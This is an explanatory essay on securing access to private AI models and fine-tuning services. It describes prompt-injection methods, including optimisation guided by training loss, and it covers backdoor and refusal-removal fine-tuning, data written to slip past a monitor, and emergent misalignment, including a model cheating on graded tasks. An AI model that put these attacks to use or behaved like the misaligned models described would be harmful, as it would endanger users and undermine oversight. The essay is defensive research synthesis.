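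Giving each person a separate credential is most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose twenty outside testers share one key and it turns up on GitHub. The owner has to cut off all twenty to stop the thief, and can't tell from its logs whose copy leaked. If each tester has their own key, the owner can see whose leaked and revoke only that one, while the other nineteen keep working. The owner does have to close each account when its holder leaves.

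A key that lasts a day is safer than one that lasts a year, but if people have to renew their keys every morning, some will write a program to do it, and that program will need a longer-lasting credential. For a contractor on a three-week project, a key that expires on the last day is a reasonable compromise, and nobody has to remember to revoke it.

Accepting requests only from the contractor's office network would stop most strangers from using a stolen credential. A rule that limits requests to a particular website is much weaker, because the program sending the request supplies the website's name, and an attacker can fake it. Leon notes that attackers can bypass this kind of limit on Google's keys.

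Safety testers are harder to accommodate. A tester might need to send 50,000 questions overnight, from rented machines whose network addresses change, to a model version added that afternoon. Restricting network addresses or setting a low cap on questions would interrupt the work, and a fixed list of permitted models would delay it. The owner could relax those limits during the test and rely more on a personal key that expires soon and on close monitoring of the logs.

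### What a spending cap would have changed

One user posted that an account that normally spent $180 a month had been charged $82,314 in two days. The figure is self-reported, so it is weaker evidence than a bill or a statement from the provider, but it is a good example of what a cap does.

At $180 a month, $82,314 would have paid for about 38 years of normal use. Spread evenly over 48 hours, it comes to about $1,715 an hour. At that rate, a monthly cap of $540, three times the usual spending, would have stopped the charges after about 19 minutes and saved more than $81,700.

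In practice, the saving might be a little smaller. If the provider counted usage an hour late, another $1,715 in charges would build up before the cap took effect. A budget alert protects much less, because it sends a warning but doesn't stop usage. If nobody read the email for eight hours overnight, the bill would grow by about another $13,700.

A daily cap would have worked even better. The account normally spent about $6 a day, so a cap of $20 would have limited the loss to $40, or $60 if the two days of charges fell across three dates. But many people use models unevenly. A company that runs one large job at the end of each month would reach a $20 daily cap halfway through it, and an online shop might lose its assistant on its busiest day. An attacker could also use up the cap deliberately to shut the assistant down. Separate caps for each key reduce this risk, because someone who steals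 a contractor's key then can't use up the customer service assistant's budget.

A cap does much less to protect information. At a price of $10 for a million tokens, $540 buys 54 million tokens, or roughly 40 million words of answers. An attacker might get one confidential fact from a fine-tuned model for a few cents.

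## Checking whether access makes prompt injection easier

Someone who steals a key and injects a prompt into their own session affects only that session. To harm anyone else, they have to get another person's assistant to read their text, and the key doesn't give them a way to do that.

The attacker also needs wording that the assistant will obey, and access can help them find it. A model reads the system prompt, the user's request and any document it has fetched as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but nothing forces a model to treat a document only as information. Whether an instruction hidden in an email works may therefore depend on how the attacker phrases it.

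Someone with access can practice attacks on the model the victim uses, use numbers from the back-end interface to see how close a failed attempt came to working, or develop an attack on one model and use it on a related one. Someone who can edit a system prompt that everyone shares can write malicious instructions directly into it, without prompt injection.

### Rehearsing on the victim's model

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured how much trying several wordings helps an attacker. They attacked Laya, a small open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, much as a company might sort support tickets. They put a filter for suspicious text in front of a fine-tuned version and tried 34 injections that the filter's rules were not based on. The average injection made the model pick the attacker's option on 18% of the items it otherwise got right. An attacker who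 could try all 34 on each item and keep the best would have succeeded on 84%. For a version trained to resist injections, the figures were 5% and 58%.

The higher figures apply to an attacker who can see which attempts worked. An attacker who emails 34 injections to a stranger's assistant may never find out, and the stranger may notice the odd emails. With access to the same model, the attacker can try the injections in private and then send only one that worked in testing.

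In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind at Google DeepMind. A group of AI agents that shared notes attacked models with tools in 100 invented scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a tutoring session, and the attacking agents plant text in the booking system's reply to make the model record someone's blood pressure as well. The attackers' goals were often harmless like this, so that a model could not pass the test just by recognising danger.

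Gemini 4 Argon resisted best. The attacker tricked it in 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34% within the full budget of 320. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 66% and 90%. The attacker tricked three open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 99% of the scenarios. A cap on requests therefore gives some protection to a strong model but little to a weak one.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and seeing it can also help an attacker. When a weaker attacker could read Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning, the attacker's success rate within 150 attempts rose from 27% to 39%. An owner should therefore check whether its back-end interface shows outsiders any reasoning that the public product hides.

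Experience mattered even more. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of the scenarios when it started with no collection of strategies, and in 95% when it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. This is a good reason to let access expire, because someone who keeps a key for a year can build up a similar collection.

A key holder might also use the private model to write prompt injections. Within 150 attempts, attacks written by open-weight models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of the scenarios, while attacks written by Argon itself succeeded in 13%. The researchers ran the Gemini attackers without safety classifiers, so a model without safeguards might help an attacker even if no victim uses it.

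All these figures for Gemini come from tests without the defences that Google puts around the model. With those defences on, a different attacker tricked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using 25 attempts for each. The scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts all differed from the main test, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the defences alone.

An attacker with access to a bank's private model can rehearse a prompt injection only approximately if they don't know the system prompt, tools and filters of the assistant that customers use. A bank can often give a contractor who tests its model a dummy system prompt instead of the real one.

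### Reading how close an attempt came

Token probabilities and training losses both let an attacker improve a failed attempt step by step. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, express the attacker's aim as a formula. The attacker looks for the text x that minimises

−log P(target output | trusted text, x)

The trusted text is the system prompt and the user's request, and the target output is what the attacker wants the model to write. P is the probability that the model writes the target output after reading the trusted text followed by x. The value of −ln P is 6.9 when P is one in a thousand, 0.7 when P is one half, and 0 when the target output is certain. A lower value means the injection is closer to working.

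Some model providers used to return enough token probabilities to calculate this, but several have since withdrawn them or now return only the few most likely. Fine-tuning can reveal much the same information, because the training loss for an example is normally −log P(correct answer | input), which has the same form as the attacker's formula. If an attacker submits an input containing an injection and gives the target output as the correct answer, the reported loss indicates how close the injection is to working.

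Training normally changes the model, so the losses would soon apply only to a model that nobody else uses. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. Labunets and colleagues set it so low that the model stayed practically the same, and the losses still applied to the version Google was serving to everyone.

Google didn't publish how it calculated the loss, so the researchers compared it with probabilities from another Google service. The two agreed almost perfectly for long answers. For short answers, they differed by an unknown amount that varied with the input. This made the loss a noisier guide, but the attempt with the lowest loss was usually still among the best few.

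They then tested 40 known injections, most of which asked the model to give a false answer or summary, or to send the user to a fraudulent website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did what the attacker wanted without mentioning anything suspicious.

| Version of the injection | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 27.5% | 42.5% |
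| Altered with random numbers in place of the loss | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Altered with the training loss as a guide | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The random-number version shows how much an attacker gains just by making many changes and keeping the best. Using the loss raised the success rate by about another 21 percentage points on each model. That is only eight or nine more successes out of 40 injections, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it was similar on both models. When the injection tried to send the user to a fake password page, the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time on Flash and 20% on Pro.

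The whole experiment cost less than $10 because Google didn't charge for fine-tuning. Each injection took about 15 hours on Pro and 60 on Flash. Both models are now several generations old, and these percentages don't apply to current ones. The underlying problem remains for any service that gives outsiders precise training losses.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google limited the learning rate and set a minimum batch size of four, so the model trains on at least four examples in each step. Google described the first change as a cap, but in effect it is a minimum. Attackers can no longer choose a rate so low that the model hardly changes, so the losses describe the original model less accurately. With the larger batches, each reported loss reflects several examples, and an attacker can't easily tell which attempt did well. The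 loss still carries some information, so the attack is harder but may still be possible.

Restricting low learning rates and separate losses also hurts honest developers. Low learning rates often make training more stable, and the best rate depends on the size of the dataset. A separate loss for each example helps developers find bad data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters and one letter has the wrong patient's notes attached, an unusually high loss might reveal the error. If the hospital saw only the average loss for a batch of four letters, the other three could hide it.

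Labunets and colleagues doubted that limits like these would work as a general solution, because developers need the same controls that attackers misuse. They also expected shuffling the results to help little, since an attacker could still work out which loss belonged to which example. An owner that runs its own fine-tuning service could instead show detailed losses only to its own staff and give contractors a summary when the job ends. This suits contractors who only supply examples, but not those hired to improve the training.

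### Carrying an attack over from a related model

An attacker who can't reach the victim's model may be able to reach a related one. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested the case where a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private. They made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight open models, using examples that included general instructions, code and maths problems. They then wrote jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests without querying the version they meant to attack, but they did use the other four versions of the same model, since a real attacker could make similar ones.

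On average, 62.6% to 89.0% of the jailbreaks worked on both the original model and its hidden fine-tuned version, depending on the original model. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning leaves many weaknesses in place. But the figures may not hold for prompt injections, because the attacker's text has to compete with someone else's request, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Attacks transferred much less successfully in some conditions. A well-known older method succeeded only 9.4% to 39.6% of the time. The new method's success rate fell to between 54% and 76% on models that were also trained on human preferences, and it usually fell when the attack came from an unrelated model. It averaged about 37% when that unrelated model was Llama 2 13B.

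Tan and colleagues also proposed a defence, in which the company secretly rearranges the public model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. On the four models they tested, this reduced the attack's success rate to between 18% and 31%. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a change, and it would be good to see another group reproduce it.

In November 2026, Khan and P tested actual injections on six versions of Laya. The injected sentences succeeded 55.8% of the time on the public model and 31.2% on a version fine-tuned from it. The same injections tended to do best on both, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across 45 attacks (1 would mean exactly the same order). An attacker could therefore use the public version to choose injections for the private, fine-tuned one, though they would probably work less often. Injections succeeded only 2.7% of the time on a version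 with extra training against them. Laya is small and can't write text, and the test items were synthetic, so chatbots may behave differently.

Training losses seem to be less useful when the attack moves to another model. Labunets and colleagues built injections on Gemini 1.5 Flash and tried them on other Gemini models, where they succeeded 60% to 89% of the time. But injections built with random numbers instead of losses came within five points of that on every model at the default settings. For injections built on the older 1.0 Pro, using the losses still gave a lead of 10 or 11 points on the 1.5 models. An owner that hides the losses for its private model therefore removes some of the risk to that model, but probably less of the risk to related models.

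It isn't always obvious which models are closely related. *ThinkTrap* (2025) found that prompts that made a model reason at enormous length lost much of their effect on other variants in the same family, but kept most of it on models fine-tuned on the same data. If a company trains two models on the same customer emails, an attack on one might work on the other even if they started from different public models.

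Attackers can benefit more from practising on a more resistant model, because injections that work on it may be more likely to work on other models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested web-browsing agents and found that an average of 82.5% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on the less resistant DeepSeek-R1. Giving outsiders only the most hardened version of a model may therefore still be risky, because an attack that beats that version may well beat the weaker ones that customers use.

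### Testing what access adds

Before granting access, a model's owner can measure how much it would help an attacker. One team of testers gets only what the public has, and another also gets the access under consideration. Both teams attack the same assistant through the same channel, such as email, with the same time and budget. The difference in their success rates is a reasonable estimate of the added risk.

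The team without access will probably have some success. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built injections on open models without querying the targets. The injections succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five targets, and 36.6% of the time on tasks they hadn't used in training. Two of the targets were models they had built the injections on, which probably raised the average, and all five are now old.

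The test needs enough scenarios. With 100 of them, a gap of 5 percentage points between the teams could easily be chance, while a gap of 20 probably isn't. The test assistant should have the same filters and permissions as the real product. If the product can't send email, for instance, the extra access may lead to more successful injections without letting anyone steal a document.

### Editing a prompt that everyone shares

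At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it, but did not say who had made it.

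The new instruction reached Grok through the operator's own channel, so it wasn't a prompt injection. Developers often defend against injection by training a model to prioritize its system prompt, which would have made Grok follow the new instruction more reliably.

There is no evidence that an outside party made the change. It happened 13 days after the news of the leaked xAI key, but nothing published connects the two. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an insider made the change. But an outside contractor with permission to edit a live prompt could do the same.

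xAI already had a review process, but it told the public that someone had "circumvented" it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. A rule that people can skip gives little protection. It is safer if the server rejects any prompt without a second person's approval and raises an alarm when the live prompt differs from the approved one. Outsiders can still suggest changes and try them on a test copy.

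xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to Newsday. This lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but it also shows attackers the exact trusted text that their injections have to overcome. For a public chatbot with little private information, publication is probably worthwhile. A bank's assistant has more to lose.

Reviewers can't always foresee what a new instruction will do. In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after another change to its instructions, and xAI removed the directive. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). An owner should therefore test a new prompt on a few hundred ordinary questions before using it, even if everyone involved means well.

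### How good the defences were in late 2026

Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the injections people had written for a large public competition worked on the best models (recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude). Their own automated attacker still tricked Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios, so good results against known attacks are weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

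Developers can train a model to resist injections, add filters that look for them, or design the surrounding system so that an injection can do little. Training Laya reduced the success rate of new sentences from 33% to 3%. It helped much less against invisible characters and similar tricks, which still made the model lose 20% of its right answers, compared with 25% before. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, so variety probably matters more than size.

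Filters have a similar weakness. Khan and P's filter reduced the attacks it was designed for by 72%, but reduced attacks that used new injected sentences by only 27%. They also set detectors to a false positive rate of 5% on familiar material, but the rate was between 8% and 18% on unfamiliar material. For a company with 10,000 harmless emails a day, that could mean as many as 1,800 false alarms instead of 500.

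The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). The centre compared it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from data, so the centre thinks defenders can only make prompt injection less likely or less harmful.

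Attackers have begun to use prompt injection outside laboratories. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. It adds that prompt injection had not yet caused a widely known disaster at a large company, and that the best-known examples were still researchers' demonstrations.

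### Limiting what an injected model can do

Some injections will succeed, so an owner should design the system so that a successful one can do little harm. An assistant is most dangerous when it can read sensitive data, receive text from strangers and send information out. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that security specialists at Amazon and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend never giving one component all three abilities. An assistant that summarises a company's email needs to read private messages and strangers' text, so it shouldn't also be able to send messages on its own.

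The specialists also advise against relying on the system prompt to keep information private. If an assistant can read every employee's salary and its prompt restricts each person to their own, an injection can override that restriction. It is safer for the database to return only the records that the person asking is allowed to see, because then no injection can make the model reveal others.

A separate program should also refuse every tool call that the owner hasn't expressly allowed, and a person should approve any call that could do serious damage. But checking one call at a time may not be enough. Kurakin and colleagues note that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. The program therefore needs to consider what the assistant has already done.

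These restrictions make assistants less useful, and SC Media reports that companies have abandoned trials because their agents could not do the job. In a more ambitious design called CaMeL, the model proposes actions and a separate program uses fixed rules to allow or block them, but no mainstream agent tool had adopted it by August 2026. For now, the simplest compromise is often to have the assistant draft a message and a person send it.

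With that arrangement, the email with white-text instructions to forward invoices to a stranger can make the assistant draft a message, but the invoices go out only if someone sends the draft without checking it. The email might still make the assistant give a false summary, such as one that replaces a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Anyone about to pay an invoice should check the account number against one the supplier has already confirmed.

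## Screening fine-tuning jobs for hostile use

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves in every conversation until someone takes the new version out of service, whereas a successful prompt injection usually affects only one conversation. An owner that lets outsiders submit fine-tuning jobs therefore has to check those jobs as well as the outsiders' prompts.

### From upload to finished model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters in its own style. It turns a few thousand old letters into training examples, each pairing a doctor's notes with the letter the model should write from them. The hospital uploads the examples in one file, picks a base model and sets how many times to train on the file.

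In supervised fine-tuning, the service gives the model a batch of notes, calculates the training loss, adjusts the weights slightly to make the hospital's letters more likely, and then repeats the process with the next batch. Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grading program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

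When fine-tuning ends, the hospital gets a name for its new model, and its software includes that name in requests to the API. The weights normally stay with the provider.

### Why a few examples can undo safety training

Qi and colleagues compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI is retiring the last versions of that model, with an end date of October 2026 according to its *Deprecations* page.

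Newer models have the same weakness. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests paired with answers. Before training, Llama 3.1 answered 1.5% of a separate set of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 answered 12.1% and Mistral answered 23.6%. After five passes through the examples, all three answered more than 95%.

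A larger model was no better at resisting attempts to remove its refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it still did as well on general tests as before. None of these models is as capable as the flagship models of late 2026, so it is unclear how many training examples it would take to remove a flagship model's refusals.

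A small number of fine-tuning examples is enough to undo a model's safety training because the examples don't have to teach the model any facts. It learns about chemistry and computer security during its original training, and safety training then teaches it when to decline. An attacker only has to reverse that refusal behavior, which is much the same for weapons, fraud and malware.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this in the gradients, which show how a training step would change each weight. The steps that strengthen refusals lay along a small number of directions, while those that improve maths or coding spread over many more. A single example of a proper refusal was enough to find the main safety direction. A few hostile examples that push the weights in the opposite direction can therefore weaken refusals on subjects the examples never mention.

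Training steps for ordinary tasks also tended to point partly against the safety directions, which helps explain why even harmless training can weaken refusals. Llama 3.1 answered 1.5% of harmful requests before training on a set of database queries, 28.5% after five passes through the set, and 45% after 20. After 20 passes through a set of maths problems, it answered only 14.5%.

Providers can try to protect refusals during training, such as by mixing examples of good refusals into the customer's data. The best of four existing methods kept Llama 3.1 at 4.6% after five passes through the hostile examples, but only at 26.4% after 20. Zhang and colleagues propose removing the part of each training step that points against refusals. If a step would change the weights by (3, −2), where the second number is movement along the refusal direction, their method changes it to (3, 0). A real model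 has billions of weights and more than one direction to protect. The researchers report that the method preserved nearly all of the original safety, even under hostile training.

But the theory behind this kind of protection is disputed. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changes to safety and changes to ability did not separate cleanly. A provider should therefore test the protection on its own models before relying on it.

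### Four kinds of harm and who is exposed

Hostile fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, give it a dangerous skill or plant a backdoor. Narrow training can also make a model misbehave much more broadly, sometimes without anyone intending it. Who is at risk depends on whether the new version is used only by whoever trained it or by other people as well.

| Change to the model | If only the person who trained it uses it | If it serves other people |
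|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | Outside victims, such as the targets of a fraud | Also its users, who may get dangerous advice |
| A dangerous skill | Outside victims | More outside victims, because any hostile user can use the skill |
| A backdoor | Usually nobody | Users whose requests contain the trigger |
| Broad misbehaviour | Mainly the person who trained it | All its users, on almost any subject |

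Adding a skill is much harder than removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own training methods and assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The resulting model scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. Some of the gain in biology came from answering questions that the released version refused. Training on example answers, which is what most fine-tuning services offer, barely improved the model's hacking.

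OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result because it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. Even so, the finding suggests that an owner should worry first about what its model can already do. If the model can break into a company's network, removing its refusals is dangerous even if the attacker teaches it nothing new.

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if somebody else uses the model. For example, a contractor could train the hospital's letter-writing model to recommend a particular private clinic whenever the notes mention knee surgery. The letters would otherwise be fine, and the hospital might use the model for months before anyone noticed. A backdoored coding model can also harm people who only use the software it writes.

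In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it suggested random expired medicines to a bored user. Researchers call this broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers have since produced the effect under many other conditions.

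A model fine-tuned only on examples of bad code can learn to misbehave in general, which seems odd. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn just the narrow behaviour, but only with an extra penalty during training. Without the penalty, training tends to produce general misbehaviour because it fits the examples with a lower loss and is more stable.

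The effect doesn't always spread so far. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task. The size of the effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises researchers for using only about fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten, because the result then depends heavily on which questions they chose.

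An honest customer can cause this by accident. For example, a software company that fine-tunes a model on its old code may be training it on years of security flaws.

### Checking the customer, the data, the model and its use

A provider can check who is submitting a fine-tuning job, screen the training data, test the finished model and monitor how people use it.

**Identity checks** matter most when a provider would otherwise accept jobs from anyone with a credit card. A verified customer has more to lose, and the provider knows whom to cut off. But these checks don't catch someone using a stolen training key, who looks exactly like its owner, or an honest customer who unknowingly submits bad data. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers most often assume an attacker who can slip examples into the training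 data but has no direct access to the model. If three contractors supply letters for the hospital's model, the hospital should record which letters came from whom.

**Data screening** usually filters the examples before training starts. It catches crude attempts with little effort, but harmful training data can pass a filter that checks each record separately. In a test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Claude wrote data that made a small research model misbehave and still passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own. Claude needed many attempts and could practise against the monitor. Anthropic uses such monitors as one of several defences.

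In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that data with little effect alone can create a backdoor when combined with harmless data. Two files that a provider approves separately may therefore be unsafe together, so the provider should screen the complete set and test the resulting model.

Filters also flag harmless examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10.75% of the records in HelpSteer, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. One flagged record was a mild reflection on why people fear death. A provider that rejected every file with a flagged record would turn away many honest customers. The filter would probably flag an even larger share of a hospital's letters.

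**Tests of the finished model** show what the training did, whatever the data looked like. The provider can give the same harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one. If the original refuses 95 of 100 and the fine-tuned model refuses 40, fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse, even if the customer meant no harm. But standard questions can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

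**Monitoring in use** can catch what the earlier checks missed. Safeguard classifiers still work after fine-tuning, but they detect dangerous subjects, so they would miss a letter that recommends a private clinic. The hospital has to find such letters itself by having a doctor read a sample.

Using several of these checks is safer than perfecting one. When Li and colleagues tested defences for their survey, those built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also varied a lot between models, so a provider should repeat its tests when it changes the base model.

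### An AI agent that audits jobs

Egler and colleagues tried to combine evidence from the training data and the fine-tuned model. They gave an AI agent both, along with the original model, and asked it to rate the job's risk from 0 to 10. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4 because the safeguards on Opus blocked some of the material that an auditor has to handle.

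The agent could use six tools, in any order and as often as it liked:

- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset, written by another model
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- run 330 standard harmful requests and get the share that the model answered
- run those requests in a form adapted to what it had found in the data
- write and run Python code

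An auditing agent might begin by looking at a few dozen training examples. If they all had the same unusual system prompt, the agent could use that prompt when asking the original and fine-tuned models for a phishing email. If the original model refused and the fine-tuned one wrote the email, the agent would have good evidence that the training was responsible.

The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to reproduce eight attacks from earlier research, including a backdoor and a case of emergent misalignment. They confirmed that each attack worked before including it. They also trained five benign models: two on general-purpose datasets, one on data about proteins and disease, one on Kashmiri texts, and one on insecure code written for teaching, which doesn't cause emergent misalignment.

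The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times, which gave 160 audits of hostile models and 100 of benign ones. With the full set of tools, and with scores of 9 or higher counted as alarms, it detected 56.2% of the hostile jobs (about 90 of 160 audits) at a false positive rate of 1% (one of 100 audits).

| What the agent could do | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% |
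|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Question both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question both models and adapt the requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use the full set of tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Of the agent's tools, reading the training data helped most, mainly because it showed the agent what to ask the models. An owner that hires an outside auditor but withholds the training data, perhaps for privacy, loses much of the benefit of the audit.

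The 1% false alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. If the provider accepts no false alarms, the table shows that detection with the full set of tools falls from 56.2% to 6.2%. One false alarm in 100 audits would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 5%, or a small fraction of 1%. The uncertainty is even greater because the audits covered only five benign models. A provider's customers train models on legal contracts, video game dialogue and thousands of other things that the test didn't include.

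The 56.2% detection rate is an average over eight attacks, and the rates for individual attacks varied widely. The agent detected every attack at least once, but it rarely detected the hardest one. If a provider's attackers all used that attack, its detection rate would be much lower than the average suggests.

Some alarms on benign models had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent or useful, and the teaching model could supply working exploits. The alarm on the protein model was more clearly a mistake, because the agent took the model's training data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues note that a good enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave, so better auditors could raise more false alarms this way.

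Repeating the audit caught many more hostile jobs. In one version, ten agents audited the same job, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. Given only the data and both models, this group detected 49.4% of hostile jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so eleven audits would cost about a tenth as much as the training.

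A hostile customer might also attack the auditing agent by putting a prompt injection in the training data, which the agent reads. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expected that a skilled attacker might succeed. The provider should therefore not let the agent approve jobs alone or give it tools that can reach other customers' data.

These results date from October 2025. Newer models would probably make better auditors, but attackers can use newer models too.

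### Ten hostile jobs among 10,000

Hostile jobs are probably rare, so even with a 1% false positive rate, most of the jobs the agent flags would probably be honest. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are hostile. At the rates in the study, the agent would catch about 6 of the hostile jobs and miss about 4. It would also wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs.

The share of alarms that are right is

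hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of jobs that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With h = 0.001, d = 0.562 and f = 0.01, the answer is 5.3%, so roughly one flag in 19 is right. If the true false positive rate were 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms, and only one flag in 90 would be right.

The example's total of 10,000 jobs is plausible. OpenAI once wrote that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service since August 2023. The number of hostile jobs is a guess, however, and it greatly affects the share of flags that are right. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were hostile, that share would be more than a third.

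Holding back the finished model while a person reviews the flagged job makes more sense than automatically banning every flagged customer, which would ban about 18 honest customers for each attacker. If a review takes an hour, the 106 or so flags would take one reviewer nearly three weeks, a workload a large provider could easily handle. The customers would have to wait, but few would lose their accounts by mistake. The four hostile jobs that the agent missed would still go through, so the provider also needs to monitor models in use.

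A company that lets a few contractors fine-tune one private model is in a much better position to screen jobs. With 20 jobs a year, it could expect a false alarm about once every five years. With so few jobs, it could also run ten audits on each and have an employee read a good sample of the training data. Knowing who the contractor is helps more than a score does, because the company knows what the job is supposed to achieve and can ask about examples that don't fit.

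### When an honest job has weakened the model

Reviewers will often find that a flagged customer did nothing wrong, but that the fine-tuned model refuses fewer requests than the original. Seth and colleagues argue that the developer who fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure and repair this loss of refusals. The provider can test for general dangers, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model knows which requests its model should refuse.

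They measure the damage by comparing the model's average refusal rate on seven sets of questions before and after training. A model that refused everything would score very well on that measure but would be useless, so they also count how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

There are four main ways to repair a model:

| Repair | What it needs | Main drawback |
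|---|---|---|
| Patch the weights to restore the earlier safety training | The weights, plus safer copies to compare them with | May miss the part of the model where the problem is |
| Train again with protection for refusals | The original training data | Takes hours |
| Train the model to stop producing harmful content | Examples of what to forget and what to keep | May hide knowledge that light retraining brings back |
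| Adjust the model's internal calculations as it runs | Control of the computers that run it | Leaves the weights unrepaired |

When a service keeps the weights, its customers can't patch them or adjust the model as it runs. They can usually retrain with examples of good refusals mixed in, but this may not be enough. In Zhang and colleagues' test with database queries, Llama 3.1 answered 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 28.5% after five training passes. Mixing in such examples lowered the latter figure to 20%. Fewer passes would do less damage, and a well-written system prompt may make fine-tuning unnecessary.

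### OpenAI's closure and what other providers offer

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start jobs themselves, for much the same reason. It told developers by email that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompts are now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). OpenAI did not give security as a reason, and one customer guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company wanted to save money.

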